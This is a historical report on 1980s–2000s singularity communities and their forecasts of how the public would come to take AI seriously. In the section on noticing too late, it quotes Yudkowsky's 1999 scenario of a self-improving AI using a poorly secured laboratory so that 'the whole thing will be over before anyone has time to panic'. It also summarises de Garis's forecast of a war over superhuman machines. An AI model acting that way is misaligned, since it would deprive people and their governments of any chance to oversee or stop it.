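# What early singularity communities expected of the public, and how opinion on AI turned out

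## Who were the early singularity communities, and what did they expect of the public?

From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, a few small groups of futurists, many of them in the United States, argued that machine intelligence and other new technologies would soon transform human life or end it. They called the expected turning point the singularity. Few people outside the groups took the idea seriously. Members had views on whether everyone else would come to see the stakes, what that would require, and whether it would help, but the groups never settled on one doctrine. In this report, a "public awakening" means that most people come to see that advanced technology could transform or end human life, and act on it.

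### What they meant by the singularity

The word "singularity" had at least three senses. The first comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who first published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his writings. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". People can roughly predict one another because their minds are of the same kind, but they can't predict a mind far beyond their own, so Vinge's singularity is above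 all a limit on prediction.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word "singularity" for something closer to the opposite, a predictable acceleration of technology. In his account, people use better tools to build still better ones, so change speeds up. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. If progress follows smooth exponential curves like that one, a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive, including artificial intelligence.

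The third sense goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI who became the most energetic organiser in these circles, compared the process to nuclear fission. If each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements multiply. If the average is one half, a single improvement leads to about one more in total and the process dies out.

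Yudkowsky (2007) compared the three senses of "singularity" in a post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought their modest versions supported one another but their strong versions conflicted. For instance, extrapolating Moore's law to 2099 assumes that the world will be predictable after superhuman minds appear, which Vinge denied, and that those minds would not speed up progress, which Good argued they would. Most writers of the period mixed the senses anyway. They shared the idea of a point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. For the public, the difference matters in practice because smooth acceleration would give people decades of visible signs, while an intelligence explosion might give them very few.

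### The groups

The oldest group was the Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded in 1986, the year he published *Engines of Creation*. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the institute's purpose as preparing the world for molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's proposed technology for building objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Its meetings were small and brought in scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. By its own account, the institute billed a weekend gathering in May 1999 as an event for 200 people.

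The Extropians, who were younger and louder, were transhumanists. They thought people should use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other human limits, and they took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosophy student from England, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The first issue had a run of 50 copies, and the magazine later had several thousand subscribers, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the Extropians. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, though the institute's 2006 closing letter, *Next Steps*, dates its founding to 1990.

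The Extropy Institute had few paying members. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360, plus another 500 people on the mailing list, and More admitted to him that the institute was only scraping by. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, a mission statement, reported 165 people at that summer's conference.

The best figures on the Extropians come from a poll of their email list in February and March 2002, which the sociologist James Hughes cites in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). More than 80 percent of respondents were men, more than half were under 30, and about 56 percent called themselves libertarians, anarchists or supporters of self-governance. On average, they expected the next breakthrough or upheaval that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, though 21 percent expected no such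 event, only more acceleration across the board. List members chose whether to answer, so the poll may not represent everyone on the list, but McClellan had met a similar group of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians seven years earlier. The group was too narrow to be a good guide to how everyone else would react.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to get away from that narrowness. They wanted a more academically respectable group that was open to transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom dates the founding to early 1998, Hughes to 1997. The association had about 1,500 people signed up as "basic members" by 2002 and roughly 3,000, in more than 100 countries, by 2005. It elected Hughes secretary, and he did much of the organising.

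Yudkowsky built the last cluster. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted email list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Mark Plus, an Extropian, had coined the word "singularitarian". According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of this milieu, Yudkowsky gave the word a narrower, activist meaning, and later writers loosened it again. Yudkowsky used it for people who work to bring about the singularity, not those who merely expect it.

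The charter required members to offer time, brains, influence or money. Because the movement had too many brains relative to money, Yudkowsky proposed relaxing the standards for any millionaire who showed some interest. A second mailing list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how radical a technology a person can consider calmly. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel to build a safe, self-improving AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the name the organisation adopted in 2013, gives both dates.

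The groups had many members in common. Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the "original parent" of his own, and in 2002, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he thanked the Extropy Institute for lending SL4 its chat server. Drexler gave the keynote at the Extropians' 1997 conference, and the Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* page lists Peterson, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of a paper on AI design in time for a Foresight gathering, and Foresight announced it in the first post on its new blog. Leading Extropians, including More, contributed to the founding documents of Bostrom's association, and the Extropy Institute later affiliated with it. Adding up the groups' membership figures would therefore count some people two or three times, and even that total would be only in the thousands.

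### The four steps of an awakening

"The public will wake up" can mean that people will hear of the issue (awareness), think it real (belief), rank it high among their concerns (priority) or do something about it (action). A forecast may be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose a woman buys a house near a river, and a neighbour tells her that the river floods every few decades. She looks up the old photographs and believes it. But she has a mortgage, a new job and a child starting school, so the flood risk stays near the bottom of her list for years. When the next town floods, she thinks of little else for a week, but she still doesn't call the insurer. At each point an observer could truthfully say that she "knows about the flood risk", but could predict very little from that about what she will do.

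Transhumanists had their own example of the gap between awareness, belief and action in cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger introduced the idea in a 1962 book, and it has occasionally made the news since, notably in 2002, when a cryonics company took in the body of the baseball star Ted Williams. "Alas, the masses did not line up for the ride," Bostrom writes. Most people who had heard of cryonics presumably did not believe in it, but believers delayed too. McClellan lists "cryocrastination" among the words the Extropians had invented, evidently for putting off the paperwork. One Extropian he interviewed, Romana Machado, included getting a cryonics contract in an essay on five things readers could do right away, alongside looking after their minds and their finances. If people this committed needed the reminder,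 people in the movement already knew that believers often failed to act.

### What they hoped and feared

Members also disagreed about whether a public awakening was worth having. Hughes wanted transhumanism to win a mass following. More's institute gave itself an "educational role" in bringing its ideas to the public, to encourage what it considered more rational beliefs. Others worried about what an alarmed public might do. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and later the institute's president, announced a coalition to defend new technology against "neo-Luddites", meaning opponents of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Some doubted that public opinion would matter much in the end. Vinge expected the singularity to become a commonplace idea as it drew near, but thought it might still come as a surprise, and that even governments in deadly fear of it could not stop it. In a 1993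 exchange that Goertzel quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that it didn't matter what people did, because the machines would leave them behind.

Yudkowsky's position in 1999 was somewhere between these. His list was for insiders, and he turned away anyone who needed an introduction to the subject. But its first listed topic was "Popularizing the Singularity," and he also promised at the outset to post some data on how the average internet user reacted to the idea. The interest continued on SL4. In April 2001, a poster with the screen name Arctic Fox (2001) directed Extropians to recent SL4 discussions of the public reaction to the singularity and of how the Singularity Institute should handle the media.

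### What survives of the record

Much of the evidence for these views is old email. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages including the list's successor. The gaps are worst for the early years. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, recalled in 2006, in remarks quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, that the list at first had a policy of "quasi-secrecy" about its archives and that much of the discussion had been lost as a result. The other sources are essays on personal websites, some magazine and newspaper articles, and a few books.

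The date of each essay matters because the writers kept changing their minds. Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and by 1 September had declared large parts of it obsolete. The histories also need careful reading, because Bostrom co-founded one of the organisations he describes, and Hughes was arguing for a change in the movement's politics while he wrote about it. McClellan and Goertzel were more detached, but both were drawn to the most colourful characters.

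A few people also wrote far more than their share. The archive averages about 65 messages per author, but individual totals must have varied enormously, since McClellan describes the most committed members posting vast tracts every night. By 2002 the list had a limit on posting. One member, Dossy (2002), objected to the rule, while another defended it as a rough check on those who sent many messages a day. The group was smaller still when the subject was the singularity itself. Eight people wrote all 15 posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection from a two-week debate with Vinge, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote four of them.

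A phrase like "the Extropians expected" is usually based on the writing of one or two prolific people. Hundreds of others read the list, but those who never posted don't appear in its archive. Some of them may have shared Vinge's fatalism or Hughes's hopes for a mass movement, and others may never have thought about the public.

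## Why did they think most people would come to take the singularity seriously?

The members who did write about the public gave at least five reasons why it would stop ignoring the singularity. Each reason assumes that technology will change, people will notice the change, and they will conclude that machines may soon outthink them. The writers focused on the technological change and said much less about why people would reach that conclusion, even though people can notice a great deal of change without reaching it.

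### Symptoms in plain sight

Vinge wrote in his 1993 paper that the singularity's approach would change the way people see the world. He expected one symptom to be machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design already spared people most low-level drudgery, he wrote, and an ever smaller elite was doing the truly productive work. Earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment had failed, but he thought that this time they would come true.

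Vinge also expected cultural symptoms. Science-fiction writers had felt the first effects, because when they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do, their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they couldn't imagine. He expected other creative people to have the same trouble, and had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce any visible effect. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He joked that his imagination might simply be failing with age. He dropped the eighteen-month figure when he revised the essay for the *Whole Earth Review* that winter, as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

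Vinge expected people to take time to change their minds. He thought critics of machine intelligence would have good press "for a while yet", and would deserve it, since nobody could sensibly expect human-level AI before hardware matched the human brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop, he reported, thought that was ten to forty years away (2002 to 2032). A minority thought computers might be ten billion times too weak, in which case the singularity might never come. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, so sceptics could stay respectable until shortly before it happened, and the public would have only the time between adequate hardware and working software to change its mind.

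For the symptoms to persuade anyone, people have to connect them with superhuman intelligence, and Vinge gave little reason to think they would. A translator who loses her job to a program learns that programs can translate, but she may blame her employer, retrain, or vote for a party that promises to protect her trade without forming any view about superhuman intelligence. The faster spread of ideas doesn't solve this problem, because rival explanations spread just as fast. Vinge did predict that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace, but people can be familiar with an idea without believing it.

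Vernor Vinge described what people should see if he was wrong about the singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up".

### Straight lines and curves

Kurzweil thought most people were making a specific mistake about technology, one that would keep them calm for a long time and then stop working. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called it the "intuitive linear" view. People assume that the pace of recent years will continue, partly because they remember recent years best and partly because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He described a Nobel laureate on a panel who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanotechnology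 on the grounds that it was a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted the hundred years, if measured at today's rate of progress. But he believed that the rate doubled every decade, so he expected the world to cover the distance in 25 calendar years. (A steady ten-year doubling gives about 30, but he also thought the doublings were coming closer together.)

Thirty steps of one unit add up to 30, while one unit doubled thirty times becomes 1,073,741,824, or about a billion. After twenty doublings, with two-thirds of the time gone, the total is 1,048,576, only about 0.1 percent of the final level. It passes 1 percent between the twenty-third and twenty-fourth doublings, and the last doubling adds half of the final level.

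The same arithmetic shows how much warning people would get. If they notice a technology only when it reaches some fraction *f* of its final level, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/*f*). A threshold of 1 percent leaves about 6.6 doublings, and a threshold of 10 percent leaves about 3.3. At eighteen months per doubling, that is roughly ten years and five years respectively. The time left is the same whether the trend has already run for twenty years or a century, so Kurzweil's view implies that the public would notice late and suddenly.

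Kurzweil's real-world example was the internet. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and everyone noticed. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, added a parable about a lake owner who watches for lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than 1 percent of the lake, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and his fish are dead.

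Another of his parables gives a different answer about timing. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board he has about four billion grains, a large field's worth, and the emperor starts to take notice. Thirty-two doublings are still to come. Unlike the lake owner, who learned of his problem too late, the emperor notices early because he reacts to the amount of rice he has already given up, without comparing it with the final total. So the exponential argument can't predict when the public will notice unless someone also knows how large an effect has to be before people care about it.

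Kurzweil tried to place his own time on the curve. In 2001 he counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, which put humanity about where the emperor was. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it has the same shape at every scale, and the apparent bend moves when the chart ends in a different year. A 2005 post on the economics site Econlib asked how, under a forecast like Kurzweil's, anyone would know that the world was on the path until it had almost arrived.

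Kurzweil's argument makes a fair case that people would suddenly pay attention, but a much weaker one that they would suddenly believe. Even if they notice the change, his theory of why they underestimate it gives them no reason to start judging it correctly. Someone who drew a straight line through the data at 1 percent can draw another from a higher point at 10 percent. Kurzweil himself wrote that human nature adapts to a changing pace, and he complained in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that people readily agree that change is accelerating but don't build it into what they expect. He also predicted that sceptics would treat any task machines still failed at as permanently human, even after cases like that of Garry Kasparov, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil admitted that he had needed forty years to see what was in front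 of him.

### A generation raised on computers

Yudkowsky suggested in 1997 that the public's reaction would depend less on the state of technology than on when people were born. He was replying to Damien Sullivan, who posted to the Extropians list as The Low Golden Willow (1997), in *LIT*. Sullivan had objected to a call for ideas on how to spread the group's message. He thought that if the singularity disturbed even Vinge, it would horrify most people, and that telling them nobody could stop it would make them panic and try harder to stop it. If the group had to recruit, he preferred the novels of Iain M. Banks, in which humans live well under the care of superhuman machines. He thought that future would frighten many people too, but that accepting it required only tolerance and "some expanded horizons".

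Yudkowsky (1997), in *Singularity*, replied the next day. He was 18 and had first encountered a computer at about seven. Clicking came to him as naturally as walking, and he had once caught himself dragging a finger across a printed paragraph to select it. The singularity frightened older people but felt "warm and cozy" to him. He suggested that children may have a "maturation window" during which their brains settle which things count as people. Children who encounter computers before then would never see them as alien, while adults who encounter them later could learn to use them but might not get over the strangeness.

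Within two days, members had attacked the idea on several grounds. Sullivan said that he was only 22, wasn't uncomfortable with computers, and half-seriously thought of himself as a would-be AI in a human body, yet he was afraid of being wiped out. Dan Clemmensen, who was 47 and had first used a computer at 20, wrote that he believed in the singularity and was optimistic about it, so the theory might need some modification. Yudkowsky answered Sullivan that fear of being wiped out was rooted in xenophobia. He argued that people who are used to fast cars don't fear them, though a crash at 60 miles an hour would kill them. Eric Watt Forste replied that he had been robbed at knifepoint and had had a gun held to his head, and that such experiences could teach a person that some things really are out to get him.

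Under this pressure Yudkowsky weakened his claim. He called the puberty threshold "just a suggestion" in his reply to Sullivan, and told Clemmensen that he hadn't meant to exclude older people, since anyone could get used to the idea. He predicted only that his generation, or the next, would start out more comfortable with it and feel less shock. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, recalled that he and a colleague had similarly said in a lecture that the computer generation might be able to adapt to such change, "or perhaps their children".

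Sullivan then conceded that more young people would be at ease with computers, perhaps even with AIs, but wrote that the fraction who would welcome Vinge's singularity was probably "still minuscule". He based this on attitudes at Caltech, a technical university where hostility to technology was hardly an obstacle. He said he didn't know what fraction would think a singularity was possible at all.

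That last remark shows the weakness in the generational argument. Being comfortable with computers makes an idea about computers less repellent, but it isn't evidence that the idea is true. It may even make the idea feel less urgent. Yudkowsky wrote that he had begun as a fanatical advocate and now took the singularity for granted. He still devoted his career to it, but someone less driven may well stop thinking about something they take for granted. The predicted dates also left little time for younger generations to replace older ones. A child who was seven in 1986 would be 51 in 2030, the end of Vinge's window, so many adults would still belong to older generations. By 2000 Yudkowsky was aiming for 2010 at the latest, when he would be about 31 and his generation would be in charge of very little.

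### Somebody will tell them

Yudkowsky (1996) also argued, in *Extropian Form Letter*, that the idea of the singularity would spread faster than Extropian culture as a whole because it was smaller and easier to grasp and remember. He was replying in November 1996 to a member of the list who wanted to set off a "wildfire" of Extropian ideas. He asked for help with an introductory article and offered a title, "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough."

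By the time he wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky saw drawbacks in how easily the idea spread. He wrote that the safest path was a quiet one, in which rich believers in Silicon Valley would pay for the work, open-source programmers would do it, and supercomputer vendors would believe in the project or look the other way. Politicians would not interfere, television would not turn the singularity into a fad, and people hostile to technology would be worrying about something else. He doubted that this could happen, because it would work only as long as nobody outside a technophile minority heard the idea, believed it or passed it on. He expected everyone else to find out eventually, because "if we don't spread it, someone else will".

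An appendix to the plan gives the general rule behind this, which is to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. If each of 500 people on a mailing list independently had a 1 percent chance of taking the idea to a wide audience, the chance that none of them would do so would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. Yudkowsky also expected the mainstream media to notice "sooner or later" if the singularity became popular among technophiles. The argument that people would hear of the singularity is hard to fault.

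Yudkowsky expected every kind of idea about the singularity to circulate, including hostile ones. He also expected a substantial fraction of the population to react badly, either on deep moral grounds or with reflexes learned from *Star Trek*. He doubted that enough people would ever support the work for small donations to matter much. His rule of thumb was that at least 1,000 people had to read an article for one to help, though he hoped for a rate ten times higher among readers already used to radical technology.

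He also called the singularity an "awesomely powerful" idea, but his evidence for this was poor because the people he knew best were those it had already won over. People who heard of it and weren't interested had no reason to join a mailing list. Cryonics had also seemed irresistible to its enthusiasts, but few outsiders signed up. He also gave no date for "eventually", and if Yudkowsky's project had met its deadline, most people might have learned of the singularity only after it happened.

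### The fight over the dominant species

Yudkowsky hoped that opponents would stay distracted, but Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who was trying to build artificial brains, expected them to form an army. De Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, predicted that the dominant political question of the twenty-first century would be who or what should be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference on it. The Extropians knew of his forecast by August 1997, when Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised a *Wired* interview with de Garis for their mailing list. Finney noted drily that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

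De Garis later developed the forecast into a book, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), which came out in 2005, and condensed it in a conference paper of the same name. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect far beyond the human level. In the paper's scenario, brain science and nanotechnology first make it possible to build artificial brains, and companies put them into household robots, which people buy because they are useful. As the robots get smarter every year, their owners start to ask whether the machines will become as smart as they are, or smarter, and whether anyone should set a limit. These questions spread the debate from technologists to the general public.

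As the gap in intelligence shrinks, de Garis expects people to form parties. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, "Terrans" want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding to their own brains. He predicts that general alarm will turn to panic, and that Terrans will assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn factories. The Terrans will plan to strike before the machines become too strong to defeat, and the Cosmists, expecting this, will arm themselves in advance. He expects this to lead to a war late in the century that kills billions.

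De Garis's is the only one of the five arguments that explains how a visible change would lead to mass political action. It also answers the objection to Vinge's symptoms, which is that a lost job can mean many things. People who can see that their kitchen robot is cleverer than last year's model have a direct reason to ask about superhuman intelligence. But the argument requires the gap between human and robot intelligence to close slowly. People need years to watch it shrink, argue, and organise, and an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would leave no time for parties to form.

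De Garis's evidence for the split came from votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out, and the audience usually divided between 60/40 and 40/60. He took the even division as a sign that the conflict would be especially bitter. But the voters had chosen to attend and had just heard him explain why the question mattered, so the votes could not show whether anyone else would think it real or urgent. He also noticed that most people, like himself, were highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people can split evenly in a vote without forming two camps prepared to kill each other. Nearly twenty years after he called for a world conference, he wrote that the debate was still largely confined to technologists and that philosophers were mostly unaware of it.

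### Telling the arguments apart

None of these writers made a forecast in terms of awareness, belief, priority and action, so parts of the table below are inferences from their arguments.

| Argument | Awareness | Belief | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: visible symptoms | Grows as machines take over skilled work, until the idea is commonplace | Sceptics stay respectable until hardware matches the brain, then lose ground | High for jobs, unclear for superhuman machines | Possible, but unable to stop the singularity |
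| Kurzweil: exponential trends | Low for a long time, then rises within a few years | Lags behind, as people go on expecting steady change | Low until late | Little time for any |
| Yudkowsky: generations | No clear prediction | The idea meets less resistance among people who used computers as children | No clear prediction, and familiarity may lower it | Less opposition from younger generations |
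| Yudkowsky: spread of the idea | Nearly everyone, at no fixed date | Many versions compete, some of them hostile | Varies with the version people hear | Some organised opposition and very few helpers |
| De Garis: conflict | Nearly everyone, once machines approach human intelligence | Widespread among supporters and opponents alike | The leading issue in world politics | Parties, then sabotage and war |

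Widespread awareness would fit almost every row of the table, so it can't show which writer understood the public best. Other evidence would distinguish them better. If Vinge was right about symptoms, people who have seen machines take over their skilled work should come to believe in superhuman AI sooner than people whose work is untouched. If the idea spreads by itself, awareness should keep rising even in years when the technology stalls. Kurzweil's argument implies that concern will stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, so a steady climb over decades would count against it.

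A single survey in which the young are more relaxed about AI than the old is weak evidence for the generational argument, because young people may always be more relaxed about new machines and grow warier with age. A fair test would follow one generation to see whether it stays comfortable as it gets older. De Garis's forecast is the easiest to misjudge, because it requires both camps to believe that superhuman machines are coming and to care about this more than any other political issue. If most opponents of AI are worried about jobs, electricity bills or their children's schoolwork instead, they are not Terrans, even if they are numerous and angry.

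## Why did some expect the public to notice too late?

Nearly every argument for a public awakening depends on people having time to see the change, work out what it means, argue about it and get a government to act. That takes months or years, and some of the writers who made these arguments thought the transition might take less.

Vinge predicted visible symptoms, but he expected the event that set off the singularity to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined one of them protesting that the earlier models had all been catatonic and that the team was only tweaking some parameters. A month or two later, or perhaps a day or two, the human era would be over. He also thought that computer networks and better interfaces might make people themselves superhumanly intelligent. He believed most of the engineers building these technologies didn't recognise where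 the work could lead, which made the public unlikely to recognise it either.

His claim that frightened governments couldn't stop the singularity is a separate argument, because it applies even if the public notices early. He wrote that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. That is a good argument against one country acting alone, but it is weaker in the case he described, in which every government understands the threat and fears it, because each would then gain from a ban that also bound the others. Whether such a ban could work depends on inspection and enforcement, which he didn't discuss. He did think people could influence how the singularity began, much as a small push can start an avalanche, but they would have to act beforehand and might not know which actions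 would help.

### Over before anyone can panic

In August 1999 a newcomer to the Extropians list asked what people meant by "surviving" the singularity. Another member, Eugene Leitl, answered that reaching it meant crossing a sea of turmoil. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that, given a worldwide computer network, some open-source code for a self-improving AI, and a nanotechnology lab with a poorly secured internet connection, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". He added, "Or at least that's the idea."

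So Yudkowsky was describing a plan as well as making a forecast. Vinge thought a sudden transition might be terrible, but Yudkowsky at this point saw speed as a way to spare everyone the turmoil, and on that view public awareness would only have hindered his plan.

Yudkowsky also considered a slower transition. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what his movement stood for, he pictured the world a few years before the singularity, with a personal AI on every computer and programmers openly discussing how to bring about the final step. If that step happened in public and took longer than milliseconds, he wrote, "It'll be a madhouse." He expected everyone who took the singularity seriously to try anything to affect it.

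He gave no evidence for this strong prediction about how belief leads to action. The Extropians who believed in cryonics but put off the paperwork are evidence against it, although a machine taking over the world next week would feel more urgent than a death in forty years. He also assumed that public action would be frantic and uncoordinated. That might well be true if people had only just understood the problem, but after a decade of argument they might have political parties, laws and inspectors.

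### Hanson's slower world

Robin Hanson thought the dispute over speed was the central one. To get people to argue about it properly, he invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them before the debate moved to the Extropians list, according to Hanson's introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson wrote on the list that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might do almost unimaginable things if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. He wanted to know why Vinge thought much the same could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

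Vinge didn't give him much of an answer, but did rank the possible outcomes by likelihood in the posts by Finney and colleagues. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff" spread across many small networked processes. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software, and considered gentler routes less likely. Yudkowsky was bolder. He said that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend sudden, explosive economic growth.

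Hanson's own view came from economics. Making almost anything takes many inputs, including land, energy, machines, trained people, distribution and regulatory approval. If one becomes much cheaper, the others soon limit production. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. To speed up growth everywhere, a technology would have to improve nearly every kind of investment at once, including the worst project still thought worth funding. He doubted that a single invention could do this quickly. Past trends suggested that all new technology combined might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half.

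Finney suggested that laboratories might soon produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way. In his view, there had always been more ideas than people could use, and growth had been limited partly by how fast people could absorb change.

If Hanson was right, the public would live with powerful machines for decades before they transformed everything, and would have plenty of time to form opinions. But although his bottlenecks limit how fast an economy can use an invention, they don't obviously limit how fast a machine could do damage. The AI in Yudkowsky's 1999 post needs only one badly secured laboratory, not regulatory approval or a trained workforce. Hanson could reply that no such laboratory existed and that building one would take the slow cooperation of many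 people. The disagreement then depends on how much a superhuman machine could do without the rest of the economy, and economic history isn't enough to settle that.

Hanson was also less certain than this makes him sound. He told the list that he had never denied a singularity would happen, only that its supporters had given a coherent argument for one. The best argument he knew was his own finding that the world economy's doubling time had fallen in a few large steps over history. Another step might cut it to about two years within a few decades. Hanson gave this "substantial credence" but admitted he had no good theory of why it should happen.

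### Three days, three years, thirty years

The history of US environmental protection gives a rough idea of how long a public response takes. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage done by pesticides such as DDT, came out in September 1962. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970, about eight years later.

If a three-day transition had begun when *Silent Spring* was published, it would have ended before most buyers finished the book. A three-year transition would have allowed time for a good deal of public awareness and some official belief. By September 1965, Carson had testified to the Senate, and President Kennedy's science advisers had published a report supporting much of her case. But farmers could still spray DDT, and the Environmental Protection Agency was more than five years away. A thirty-year transition would have lasted until 1992, when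 the agency was nearly 22 years old and the general US ban on DDT had been in place for two decades.

Every transition that Yudkowsky predicted in 1998 would fit inside the first of those eight years. Even on Hanson's trend, a new agency would open in a world very different from the one its founders had debated, because an economy that doubles every two years grows sixteenfold in eight. At 3.4 percent a year, roughly the world rate he used for 1995, it would grow by about 30 percent over the same period.

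One case can't establish how fast governments can act, and they sometimes move much faster. In early 2020 many of them closed schools and borders within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19, though they already had health ministries and emergency powers, and people were visibly dying. A fast transition is a problem mainly for a public that waits to see it begin before preparing. People who see a three-day transition coming thirty years ahead and prepare for it have more time than people surprised by a three-year transition.

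### No fire alarm

Almost two decades after his post about nobody having time to panic, Yudkowsky argued that people would keep waiting however much time they had. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) addressed people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, was too distant for useful safety work. He said that in practice they were waiting for an event that would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start, and that no such event would come.

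Yudkowsky's argument depends on an unusual account of fire alarms. He considered a ringing alarm weak evidence of a fire, since he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of one and finding a real fire. He thought smoke under a door was much better evidence, yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when an alarm rings. His explanation was that an alarm creates "common knowledge". Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. In his view, people who hesitate over smoke are mostly worried about what the others will think, even though they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire.

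There would be signs that AGI was coming, he thought, but people would always be able to argue about them, partly because inventions often look remote until just before they arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men were at the front of their fields. Someone with average knowledge would be further behind, because an invention arrives when the best-informed group can build it.

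Researchers also tend to judge how far off advanced AI is by how hard their work feels. Yudkowsky thought this a poor guide, since people at the frontier will always find their work hard because their job is to do what isn't yet easy. Their work felt hard even though, when he wrote, one computer science graduate could do in a week roughly anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

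At a conference he attended, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured answers. He took this as a sign that their long forecasts weren't based on a real model of progress.

He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, but every *task* within 44. Yudkowsky thought the respondents were saying what sounded respectable. Readers on LessWrong suggested another possible reason, which was that the people asked about occupations had first estimated when several specific jobs would be automated, and may have given a later date for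 all occupations to stay consistent. The forecasts look unreliable either way, but the survey doesn't show that embarrassment was the cause.

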